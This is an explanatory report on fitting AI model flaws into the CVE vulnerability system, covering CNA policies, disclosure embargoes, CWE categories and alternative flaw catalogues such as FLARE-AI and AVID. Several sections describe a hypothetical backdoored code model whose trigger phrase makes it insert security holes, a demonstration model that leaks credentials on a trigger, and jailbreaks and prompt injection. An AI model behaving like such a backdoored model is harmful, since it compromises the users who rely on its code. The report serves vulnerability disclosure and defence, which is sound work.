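Several large AI developers now assign their own CVE IDs. OpenAI is a CNA, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon and IBM were on the CVE Program's August 2025 list of CNAs that regularly supply severity scores and weakness codes. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope includes the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. A hosted model is arguably a service, so that wording doesn't obviously exclude model flaws.

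These companies are best placed to write a good record because they have all the missing information. They also get the first chance to decide that no record is necessary. Google is also a Root, so if it rejected a report about its own Gemini models, the reporter would presumably want MITRE to review the decision rather than Google, but the rules require only that "an appropriate Root" do so.

OpenAI's policy of November 2025 shows how much can depend on a company's own rules. The policy excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI generally does not reserve IDs for server-side flaws. It assigns IDs only for flaws that are exploitable and "important security issues", which is a bug bar in MITRE's sense. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but for a public flaw reported on a Friday evening, the 72 hours would run out before that deadline.

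The policy also covers only vulnerabilities found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. This limit may make little difference for installed software, because a patch usually reveals that something has changed. But with a hosted model, the company could find and fix a leak of private emails without telling anyone. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosure if the harm could be significant but does not require it, and no outsider would know to complain.

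OpenAI has a separate bounty programme for AI safety problems that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it covers prompt injections by third parties and the theft of data through them. EchoLeak, which Microsoft gave a CVE ID, fits this description. OpenAI can move reports between its safety and security programmes, so a serious prompt injection might still end up in CVE. But how a company classifies a report could determine whether the public ever sees a record of it.

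### Can a company require silence?

OpenAI asks reporters not to share details of a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and keeps the report confidential in the meantime. Once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", it works with the reporter on a disclosure date. Such embargoes are ordinary practice in software security, and the CVE Program lists them among the common elements of a disclosure policy. They are a bit more troublesome for model flaws, because developers may never fully remove a flaw from the weights. The length of the embargo then depends on when the company decides that its mitigation is good enough.

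Some bug bounties pay reporters only if they agree to get the company's permission before publishing. A reporter who accepts those terms might be unable to supply the public reference that every CVE Record needs. Rule 3.2.4.2, the August 2026 requirement, obliges CNAs to offer a way to request an ID without such terms. If a CNA doesn't, it loses its right of first refusal, and the reporter can go straight to another CNA. A reporter who is a CNA with suitable scope can assign the ID directly.

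Under the rule, a company can keep a bounty with confidentiality terms as long as it also has another channel, such as an email address, that accepts requests without those terms. Reporters may then have to choose between the bounty and a published record. The rule also doesn't cancel existing contracts, so a reporter who signed away the right to publish could still face a legal claim. A temporary embargo like OpenAI's probably doesn't breach the rule, since it delays publication without preventing it.

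### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In the summer of 2026, the CVE Program announced a pilot that gives selected AI companies a new role as "AI Researcher" CNAs. The pilot mainly covers flaws that AI finds, rather than flaws in AI. In Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said it lets the companies assign IDs for vulnerabilities they discover through research with their own models.

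The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six-month trial. Participants must have a human validate each finding, supply reproducible evidence and, where feasible, propose a fix. They may not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, they must notify it and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

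According to one sentence in the terms, the pilot is meant to focus AI-enabled research on widely used "frontier labs' products and applications", which could mean the AI companies' own products. The remaining terms make more sense for other people's software, because they include instructions for contacting suppliers and open-source maintainers. A company that is already a CNA for its own products also wouldn't need the pilot to assign IDs for them. The terms never mention flaws in models.

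They also require participants to identify the product by its repository or download. Hosted models have neither, but open-weight models do have them, so one AI company could in principle report a flaw in another's open-weight model, provided that the other company isn't a CNA and the flaw meets CVE's definition. Such reports would be a useful source of evidence, because the reporting company would have both the weights and the staff to study them. The requirement for reproducible evidence would matter a great deal, because companies would be able to publish vulnerabilities in their competitors' products.

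### Too many reports is a different problem

CNAs also publish thin records because they are overwhelmed. In April 2026 NIST, which runs the NVD, announced limits on which records it would enrich with scores and product data. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that NIST marked all other records "Lowest Priority, not scheduled" and lowered the priority of its backlog from before March. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

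A record for a chatbot that federal agencies use might still qualify for enrichment. A record for a less popular model probably wouldn't, and if MITRE had published it, it could continue to lack scores and weakness codes. MITRE would rather cover more vulnerabilities than add them to every record, because finding that information takes an outsider a lot of work.

At the July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, the CVE Program heard from people who had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more. Many of the reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some contained fabricated evidence. Daniel Larson of CISA said CNAs of last resort had to make decisions from incomplete technical information, while the suppliers who could help them were overloaded. Anthropic's figures for its own searches of other people's software show a similar bottleneck, a shortage of reviewers more than of real bugs. By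 early November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate findings, or about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

A backlog at MITRE and secrecy at the company can both produce a late record with empty fields, but they need different remedies. With unlimited staff, MITRE could answer the report about the leaked email the same day, but its analysts still couldn't find out which model was running on 9 March or what the company changed on the 10th. NVD enrichment wouldn't supply those details either, because its analysts mostly work from public information. If the company published them, the report would still have to wait in MITRE's queue.

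Secrecy makes each report more work to check. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the forum about MINT, a tool her team is building to help open-source maintainers filter reports. It checks, among other things, whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist in the project, which catches some details invented by AI with very little work. A fabricated report about a hosted model contains only prompts and answers, so a CNA would have to run the prompts itself, many times, on a service that may have changed since the report was written.

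## What is the case for using CVE for AI flaws anyway?

The main argument for using CVE for AI flaws is that AI systems are software, and companies already have a process for dealing with software flaws.

### AI as a type of software

Lai and Spring made this argument in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* in August 2023, when Lai led CISA's work on AI security and Spring was a senior technical adviser there. They describe AI as "software that does fancy data processing". They mostly criticize engineering habits, arguing that AI developers have built up technical debt (shortcuts that become harder to fix later) by skipping practices that other software developers follow.

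They want AI developers to adopt those practices first. For instance, programs that open model files should protect against malicious code, and AI engineering "must institute vulnerability identifiers" such as CVE IDs. Software bills of materials, machine-readable lists of a product's components, should also include models and the data they depend on.

Lai and Spring give a practical reason for this order. An attacker who wants to change a model's output could design an adversarial input or break into the server that runs the model, so protecting the model matters most once the rest of the system is secure.

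This argument supports CVE Records for flaws like PyTorch's more directly than records for flaws in models. Lai and Spring accept that some AI-specific problems would remain. They consider adversarial inputs similar in concept to older problems, such as poor input checking, but different in practice. Spring already knew the difficulties, having co-written the thought experiment about giving gradient descent a CVE ID.

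They also point out that attackers can extract training data from models. They suggest that a company that took this risk seriously would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. This is fairly close to NVIDIA's view that leaks should be addressed with controls around the model. Such a restriction would rule out a public chatbot trained on customers' private email.

If AI counts as software, anyone who objects to including a particular AI flaw in CVE has to explain how it differs from the flaws CVE already covers, beyond the fact that it is in a model. This doesn't mean that every AI flaw belongs in CVE, which leaves out many ordinary software problems, such as programs that are slow or give wrong answers.

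Spring returned to the subject in 2026 with a talk called "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon, a conference run by the CVE Program and FIRST, an association of security response teams. According to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST conference highlights AI & CVE disclosure push* (2026), more than 500 people attended, and the speakers included staff from CISA and NVIDIA.

### What a shared name does for defenders

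The simplest use of a CVE ID is to match advisories about the same flaw. If two companies warn their customers about one model flaw under different names, a customer may investigate it twice, or may ignore the second warning because they think they have already seen it. A shared ID works as well for a model flaw as for a bug in code, as long as people can agree that both warnings describe the same flaw. That should be easy when a particular model leaks a particular email, but much harder for a jailbreak with hundreds of wordings.

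Security teams also match CVE IDs against their software inventories. Tools such as npm audit and Dependabot compare a project's libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities and warn the developer about any matches. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are immature.

The basic data for such a tool is available for published models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Every inventory had the model's name, version and package URL, a standard machine-readable address for a component. Only 39% listed any datasets. A company could therefore search its inventories for one version of a model, but usually couldn't find every model trained on a compromised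 dataset.

Erfan and colleagues created these inventories themselves with an automated tool, so the results don't show that companies keep such inventories. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), the two common inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can attach a CVE ID to a component but don't connect it to the training process or to dependent models. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, a company has to work out for itself which of its models are affected. A customer's inventory might also list a hosted product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the model behind it.

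CVE IDs also affect patch deadlines. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to US civilian agencies, the urgency of an update depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw, identified by its CVE ID, in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

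CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE ID, so even a MITRE record with little detail should get them. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

This system excludes any model flaw without a CVE ID, however many attackers use it. But an ID would help only in some cases, because an agency can delete a dangerous weight file within three days but can't retrain another company's model. The question about control also doesn't fit a jailbreak that only produces weapon instructions.

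In 2020, Spring and his co-authors worried that an ID would make a model flaw urgent even without a patch. The order partly addresses this by telling agencies to defer work on low-risk flaws, so an ID alone no longer makes a flaw urgent for them.

Purchasing rules are the least promising use of CVE IDs. A buyer might require a supplier to have no unfixed CVEs above a certain severity. That is reasonable for a database, but if every shared jailbreak had an ID, the same clause could exclude every language model on the market, and buyers would start waiving it. The clause would also favour suppliers that refuse to assign IDs. Buyers would do better to require a supplier to disclose known model flaws and explain how it limits the damage. IDs would make it easier to check whether the supplier had left any out.

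### MITRE's category for AI weaknesses

In April 2026, version 4.20 of CWE added a category for weaknesses specific to AI, CWE-1446. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* cites both Lai and Spring's post and Spring's VulnCon talk. The category has four members:

| Code | Weakness | Where the fault usually is |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Failing to detect or handle adversarial changes to an input | The recognition system, which can include its model |
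| CWE-1426 | Failing to check a generative model's output | The application |
| CWE-1427 | Failing to separate untrusted text from instructions in a prompt | The application |
| CWE-1434 | Choosing insecure settings for running a model, such as its temperature | The application or serving code |

CNAs aren't allowed to use CWE-1446 itself in a CVE Record, because it only groups other entries. They have to choose one of its four members or a more general code. None of the four describes a backdoor or memorised text, so records for those flaws would need general codes, such as the ones for embedded malicious code or exposed private information. This isn't necessarily a problem, since MITRE tells people to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or is a general one that happens to occur in AI software.

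MITRE also says that it is still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, and that much of the latest research concentrates on the attacks. The term "prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does. CWE-1427 is meant to describe the underlying weakness in the product, but CNAs have applied it inconsistently.

In the note, MITRE says that most CWE entries describe insecure *behaviour*, whether it comes from a product's design, code, configuration or data. This helps the case for covering models, because a weakness that a model learned from its training data could qualify even though nobody wrote faulty code. But MITRE also says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common software weaknesses, which is closer to NVIDIA's position.

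### A weight file with a backdoor

The best candidate for a CVE ID on a model is a published weight file with a deliberate backdoor. Suppose a company called Dogwood publishes the weights of a model that writes code, and an intruder adds poisoned examples to the training data for version 2.1. That version works normally unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, which makes it add a security hole to the code. A researcher discovers the phrase after thousands of people have downloaded the file.

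A CNA could easily fill in most of the record without knowing which weights are responsible for the flaw. The product is Dogwood's model, version 2.1, and a cryptographic hash identifies the exact file. Anyone with a copy can confirm the flaw by running the model with and without the phrase. The remedy is to stop using version 2.1, go back to 2.0 and review the code that 2.1 wrote.

NVIDIA makes an exception for cases like this because poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact", though it thinks checks on where data and files came from are often a better answer. Those checks can prevent some attacks, but they would probably miss this one. A digital signature confirms that a file is the one Dogwood published, and Dogwood published the backdoored file. Once somebody finds the backdoor, people who already have copies need a warning, which a CVE Record can provide.

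Such checks are also uncommon. Hugging Face offers model signing and automated scanning, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports limited adoption and no standard way to verify models across platforms.

The CVE Program's rule 4.1.8 allows, but doesn't require, CNAs to treat a product modified in this way as vulnerable. In a well-known precedent from ordinary software, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, in 2024. The backdoor received the ID CVE-2024-3094, and users were told to return to an earlier version, much as Dogwood's users would be.

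Two other rules limit the exception. Rule 4.1.7 forbids CNAs from treating "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. If an attacker uploaded an entirely new malicious model under a name similar to Dogwood's, a CNA might consider it malware instead of a modified product, even though defenders would want to remove it just as urgently.

Rule 4.2.18 forbids CVE IDs for flaws that people create on purpose for education or research. This probably excludes a demonstration described by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). Researchers cheaply built a backdoored open model that behaved normally until a trigger made it leak a project's credentials. The demonstration shows that the threat is realistic, but the best candidate for a model CVE is still hypothetical.

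Matching the hash could miss some affected copies. Converting Dogwood's file to another format, or storing its weights at lower precision, changes the hash but may leave the backdoor working. Safer file formats prevent a file from running an attacker's code when it loads, but they don't remove a backdoor the model has learned. Fine-tuning may not remove it either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that one backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated task, while the model still did well on that task.

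The CVE record would therefore also need to warn people about derived models. Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, which helps investigators find some of them.

### The same backdoor in a hosted model

Now suppose Dogwood never released the weights and customers use the same backdoored model through its service. Rule 4.1.8 still permits a CVE ID, and the security holes are just as dangerous, but a CVE record is much less useful to its readers.

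| Task | Published weight file | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the affected version | Compare the file's hash | Rely on Dogwood's version name or dates |
| Find affected systems | Search computers and inventories for the file | Check who used the service, and possibly which products rely on it |
| Confirm the backdoor | Test any saved copy | Test the service while the model is still running |
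| Remove the model | Delete the file | Wait for Dogwood to replace it, or stop using the service |
| Confirm the remedy | Check that the file is gone and test its replacement | See whether the known phrase still works |
| Find derived models | Test published ones | Ask Dogwood |
| Deal with the damage | Review code written by version 2.1 | Review code written during the affected dates |

The shared name and the warning to check for damage are still useful in both cases. For a hosted model, the warning may be the most valuable part of the record, because replacing the model doesn't repair the code that customers have already put into their own products. Investigating past damage is already part of vulnerability management. CISA (2026), for example, requires agencies in some situations to check whether an attacker got in before they applied a patch.

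A customer could do that only if Dogwood disclosed when the backdoored model was in service. With a weight file, an outside researcher could supply nearly all the important information even if Dogwood went out of business.

### Hidden flaws or useless entries?

Supporters of CVE IDs for models worry that security teams will miss flaws that have no record. The best evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Developers had also fine-tuned flagged models to make 419 others. One flagged sentiment-analysis model appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications.

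In the code they analysed for recurring patterns, the researchers found no sign that developers had verified a model's origin or checked it for tampering. In 261 places, the code omitted or switched off an available safeguard against malicious model files. Those developers could have reduced the risk by changing a setting, so a warning in their development tools might have helped.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. A model's name in a project doesn't prove that anyone runs it, and the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The flags also mostly concern unsafe files rather than learned behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues examined 289 flagged models, and none had been flagged for a backdoor.

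The study shows that a public warning doesn't necessarily reach the people who use a model, but not that a CVE Record would reach them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models, but say advisories alone aren't enough because tools need to trace each model through fine-tuning, packaging and deployment. They note that developers also keep using ordinary libraries with known vulnerabilities.

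NVIDIA has the opposite worry, that CVEs for models would add "noise without delivering actionable guidance", but its post gives no figures. The amount of noise would depend on what qualifies for a CVE. In 2020, before the rise of chatbots, Spring and his co-authors estimated that there would be at most several hundred records a year. Five hundred would be about 0.5% of VulnCheck's count for 2026 up to mid-November. Separate records for each of the 16,977 flagged models would equal about 17% of that count, though CVE's rules would exclude many of them or group them together.

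Even a few hundred records could take a lot of work if the cases were difficult. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. A dispute over whether a refusal counts as a security policy could easily take longer to resolve than an ordinary bug.

Readers can filter out some irrelevant records by using the tag for hosted services, although CVE's rules mention no similar tag for model flaws. They can also use CISA's assessments to decide what to look at first. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, says in *Dispatch from VulnCon* (2026) that these assessments have mostly replaced NVD's for a first estimate of risk when suppliers don't provide one.

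Whether anyone can act on a record also depends on who is reading it. A person chatting with a model that leaks data can do little except stop using it, but a company building a product on that model could keep private data away from it, restrict what it can do or choose another. NVIDIA's complaint is most convincing for a jailbreak that works on nearly every chatbot and produces only text, because most readers could do little in response to a record of it, but the complaint is much weaker for Dogwood's weight file.

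There seems to be no direct evidence on whether CVE IDs for models would help security teams or waste their time, because hardly any such records exist. In a small trial, CNAs could assign IDs to a few tampered weight files that meet rule 4.1.8, and researchers could use Nguyen and colleagues' method to see whether projects stopped using those files sooner than similar files flagged only on Hugging Face.

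## Would a separate catalogue for AI flaws do better?

A new catalogue could have rules written for AI flaws instead of program code. It could cover biased or dangerous answers as well as security flaws, and require evidence suited to attacks that work only some of the time. The two most detailed designs are Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which assesses a model against its developer's own documentation, and FLARE-AI, which sends one report to several organisations at once.

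### Judging a model by its documentation

Suppose an auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. The model's users need to know about the bias, but it doesn't fit CVE's definition of a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues designed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to cover such cases as well as security flaws. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

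Intent and scope come from an extended model card. A model card is the developer's description of what a model is for and where it fails, and the extended version would cover the whole product, including its filters. Intent is the product's purpose and expected performance. Scope is mainly a list of known problems that the developer can't or won't fix in the next year, such as a malware detector's inability to handle compressed programs.

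The same output can therefore be a flaw in one product and not in another. A language model's card might state that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for a chatbot built on it states that a filter blocks hate speech. If the chatbot produces hate speech, the flaw is in the chatbot. This approach also makes the weapon instructions much easier to deal with. If the card says that a chatbot refuses such requests, a successful jailbreak reveals a flaw, and nobody has to decide whether the refusal was a *security* policy.

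The obvious weakness is that developers write their own model cards, so a company can make prompt injection unreportable by listing it as a known limitation. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the card for an early Mistral model. The Mistral model was meant for others to build on, and its card was too sparse to support the process.

Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its model card doesn't mention, flaws in that use become reportable too. They suggest reviewing these uses every three or six months, but don't say how many users would be enough.

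A report would explain how the behaviour contradicts the card and include example inputs and outputs, though one example would be enough to submit a report. The company would check that the examples support the claim and that the behaviour violates the card. It could ask for more data, or reject the report because its examples are statistically biased. A reporter who disagreed could appeal to an independent panel.

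For hosted models, the panel is the most useful part of the proposal. It could ask the company for confidential data that might refute the report, and the panel and company would decide together whether the reporter may see it. If the data doesn't refute the report, the panel could recognise the flaw even if the company objects. Recognised flaws would go into Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), a counterpart to CVE.

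CVE's Roots can also overrule a supplier, but usually without seeing its logs. However, the CFE panel could only request data, not require it. Cattell and colleagues assume that companies would take part because they benefit from learning about flaws early. That seems reasonable for a flaw the company wants to fix, but less so for a leak it denies.

They also expect most cases to be settled without the panel. The 2024 DEF CON exercise tested this process, and its panel had to send most reports back, which is some reason to doubt that expectation. Cash prizes probably increased the number of reports, but a public catalogue would also attract people who wanted credit.

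After a company accepted a report, an automated system would keep the examples and rerun them on later versions of the model. This would catch some flaws that return after retraining, which CVE has no comparable way to check for.

No public CFE list seems to have followed the DEF CON exercise. Avijit Ghosh, one of the proposal's three authors, later helped lead work on FLARE-AI.

### One report for several companies

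*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same people about how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. It first surveys 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Forms across the 12 systems ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE's AI incident reports.

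Many AI researchers didn't know these systems existed, or didn't know which to use. They usually had to report a flaw separately to each company whose models it affected. A careful researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. It accepts reports of any violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wording is close to the second half of CVE's definition, but the policy doesn't have to be about security. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to specialist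 authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The rest of the form has a small required core, covering such things as the system, the flaw and its effects. Optional fields bring the total to as many as 30, and several would help with a hosted model:

- How the reporter reached the model, such as through a website, a developer interface or another company's product.
- Session identifiers, which the company can use to find the conversation in its logs.
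- Steps to reproduce the flaw, and statistics on how often it appears.
- Which policy the behaviour violates, and what the reporter expected instead.
- Whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to.

The software suggests recipients based on the answers, which might include several developers, the CERT Coordination Center and public databases. The reporter chooses which of them get the report, and each recipient decides what to do with it. FLARE-AI delivers reports rather than cataloguing them, and doesn't keep a copy by default. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system where organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

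Longpre and colleagues include a sample report that illustrates the remaining problems. It describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of hosted OpenAI models. The version field contains only "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which does not identify the weights, filters or settings in use, and the description gives results for two other models, ada and babbage. The sample is only an illustration, but a recipient would have to ask the sender which models had the flaw.

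Some of the people they consulted also objected to a field for the causes of a flaw, such as training data or a system prompt, because reporters often can't know them for a closed system. They suggested making the field optional and asking for the reporter's best assessment. That is sensible, but a guess could mislead people if a database later presented it as a finding.

A better reporting form wouldn't protect researchers from legal action or account suspension. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises an earlier study in which none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The study proposes two kinds of safe harbour, legal and technical. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains that the legal kind would cover only researchers who follow a company's disclosure policy and can justify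 their actions afterwards. It wouldn't stop the company from suspending their accounts, so they also need the technical kind. FLARE-AI provides neither, and Longpre and colleagues consider legal protection essential.

When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, anyone could create a report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. Researchers had tried early versions with real flaws they had found. No one has yet tested whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

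### The leaked email under both schemes

The hosted chatbot that completed a customer's email in nine of 60 attempts is a good test of a separate catalogue, because the company denied the flaw and the attack stopped working on 10 March.

Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the reporter would first read the chatbot's card. If the company had promised there that the chatbot never reveals one customer's information to another, the nine answers would contradict that promise. The company would reject the report, saying that the model had made up the text. The reporter would appeal, and the panel could ask the company to search its training data and customer database for the email. If the company agreed, the panel could establish more than any CVE Root is likely to.

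But if the card instead warned that the chatbot "may reproduce training text", the leak would be a known limitation, and the customer would have no flaw to report unless the panel made an exception. A CFE entry also could not include the full evidence, because publishing the nine answers would expose her account number again.

With FLARE-AI, the card wouldn't matter. The reporter would say that the flaw had already caused harm and that a malicious person could use it, and would include the session identifiers and the figure of nine in 60. The reporter would then send the report to the company and the CERT Coordination Center. The company could find the conversations in its logs within minutes. It could still deny the flaw, as before, but other organisations would have the report.

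| Question | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the leak qualify? | Depends on the card | Yes |
| Who decides whether it is real? | The company, then a panel | Each recipient separately |
| Which version was running? | The panel may find out | The company can look it up; others have a name and dates |
| Did the text come from the weights or a database? | The panel may find out | Unknown outside the company |
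| Was the leak possible before 3 March? | Unknown unless the company has old versions to test | The same |
| What changed on 10 March? | The panel may find out | Unknown outside the company |
| Do other products have the flaw? | Unknown | Other developers can test theirs, if they receive the report |

If the company refuses to cooperate, the panel knows no more than the reporter, and almost everything in the table stays unknown under both schemes. The public might then get a CFE entry or a copy of the FLARE-AI report, but it would have much the same gaps as the CVE Record that MITRE could already publish.

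### The catalogues that already exist

The closest thing to a working alternative to CVE is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which belongs to a US non-profit and lists the 2019 Cylance bypass. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. A relaunch in 2026 added 277 reports but no vulnerabilities. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar says that AVID will treat all new submissions as reports for now because the community has yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is. A separate catalogue has therefore run into the same definition problem as CVE.

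AVID's *Database* sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents and a "measurement" on data with a stated metric. A "detection" is a measurement that passes a threshold or a statistical test. This is a good way to record a flaw that doesn't always reproduce, because it distinguishes one screenshot from 300 trials. But none of the first 175 reports numbered for 2026 is a detection.

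Those 175 reports also give an idea of what the catalogue adds:

- 58 repeat existing CVE Records. Most concern ordinary bugs in AI software, and one has the title "Microsoft Account Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability".
- 66 describe jailbreaks or prompt injections, many of them on "multiple models". These are largely what CVE lacks.
- 51 give the results of automated tests on a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, with a separate report for each test.

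AVID thus counts a jailbreak of several models as one report and the tests of one model as 51 reports. That may be fine for a collection of evidence, but using the total to compare the security of different companies' models would be meaningless.

MITRE, which helps run CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI. ATLAS describes how attackers operate rather than which versions of a product have a flaw. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project has switched to monthly releases and added more than 20 case studies in the latest phase of work. EC-Council, a training company, puts the total number of case studies at 57.

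Such accounts are useful because they can describe an attack without settling whether the flaw behind it is a vulnerability. One ATLAS case study covers a flaw in Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many computers. Security scans left the flaw out because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Unknown attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and computing power. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time.

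In 2024, MITRE also launched a private scheme under ATLAS called AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors submit and receive anonymised accounts of real incidents. MITRE (2024) said that more than 15 companies had worked on the wider project. Colter and colleagues compare the initiative to CVE, but CVE's records are public and name the product. Anonymity may persuade a company to admit that attackers got into its system, but it also prevents customers of the same product from learning about the flaw. MITRE's launch statement and its 2026 update give no total for the incidents shared.

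The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is another private channel. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, the forum's information sharing covers jailbreaks and data poisoning. This may be the quickest way for one large developer to warn another, but it doesn't create a public record.

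Palo Alto Networks would rather extend CVE than replace it. In January 2026, the company proposed that CVE cover harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, because new standards would be accepted most quickly if they used existing systems. It also supports a US government plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would share warnings among operators of critical infrastructure.

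The proposal slightly overstates what CVE leaves out, because a tampered model such as Dogwood's can already get an ID. Extending CVE to models created as malware would be a considerable change, because the programme would then list malicious products as well as flaws in legitimate ones.

| Scheme | State in 2026 | Entries | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Flaws and Exposures | Proposal; process tested in 2024 | Apparently none | The public, if it existed |
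| FLARE-AI | Working demonstration | Doesn't store reports by default | Whoever the reporter chooses |
| AVID | Relaunched | 40 vulnerabilities; 277 new reports, plus older ones | The public |
| ATLAS case studies | Monthly releases | 57, by one count | The public |
| ATLAS incident sharing | Launched in 2024 | No published total | Trusted contributors |
| Palo Alto Networks' extension of CVE | Proposal | None | The public, through CVE |

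### Objections that would follow AI flaws into a new catalogue

A separate catalogue would largely solve the problem of scope. FLARE-AI accepts any kind of AI flaw, and Coordinated Flaw Disclosure's standard can include bias, dangerous advice and broken promises about accuracy. Either would be a better place than CVE for a jailbreak that produces only text. Both also allow statistical evidence, which a CVE Record has no standard field for.

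The need for a new catalogue of *security* flaws is less clear than it was. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE Records for machine learning flaws, one for Proofpoint and one for LangChain. Longpre and colleagues repeated the figure in 2026, but the records for GitLab, Copilot and Theia show that it is now far too low.

A separate catalogue wouldn't make flaws easier to count either. People who tested FLARE-AI weren't sure whether to list every affected model or just say that a flaw was widespread. Security researchers warned that slightly reworded prompts could flood the system with near-duplicates, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports. Such software could group similar prompts, but it wouldn't show whether they exploit the same flaw in the weights.

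The remaining difficulties come from what the company keeps private. A new form can include a field for the exact version or the cause, but adding the field doesn't give anyone the information to fill it in. The CFE panel is the only part of these schemes designed to get confidential evidence, and it doesn't require a new catalogue. The CVE Program could set up a similar panel to advise Roots on disputes about hosted models. Companies would have to agree to cooperate in either case, and a contract or law could penalize refusal.

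### Who would receive the missing information?

Several measures could supply the information directly. They differ a lot in who would benefit.

Version identifiers and a public change log would help nearly everyone. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, version, means of access and location to fix a flaw, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. A company that attached a version identifier to each answer would get the version automatically. A session link would further help its engineers, but not outsiders, who can't open the company's logs.

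An AI bill of materials would show which products contain a flawed model. Colter and colleagues recommend giving it to the end user, so a company that bought an AI product could search it for Dogwood's model even if the product's name didn't mention the model. The public probably wouldn't see the inventory. Keeping it current is also harder for training data than for software libraries because, as Cattell and colleagues warn, there are no established tools for tracking datasets that keep changing.

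An evaluator with confidential access could answer the questions that can't be answered from a version log. They might find out whether the leaked email was in the training data by searching it, and could run old weights if the company had kept them. They could then publish a short finding, such as that the model had memorised the text and that the company replaced the model on 10 March. The public would have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays for the work and whether the company can veto publication.

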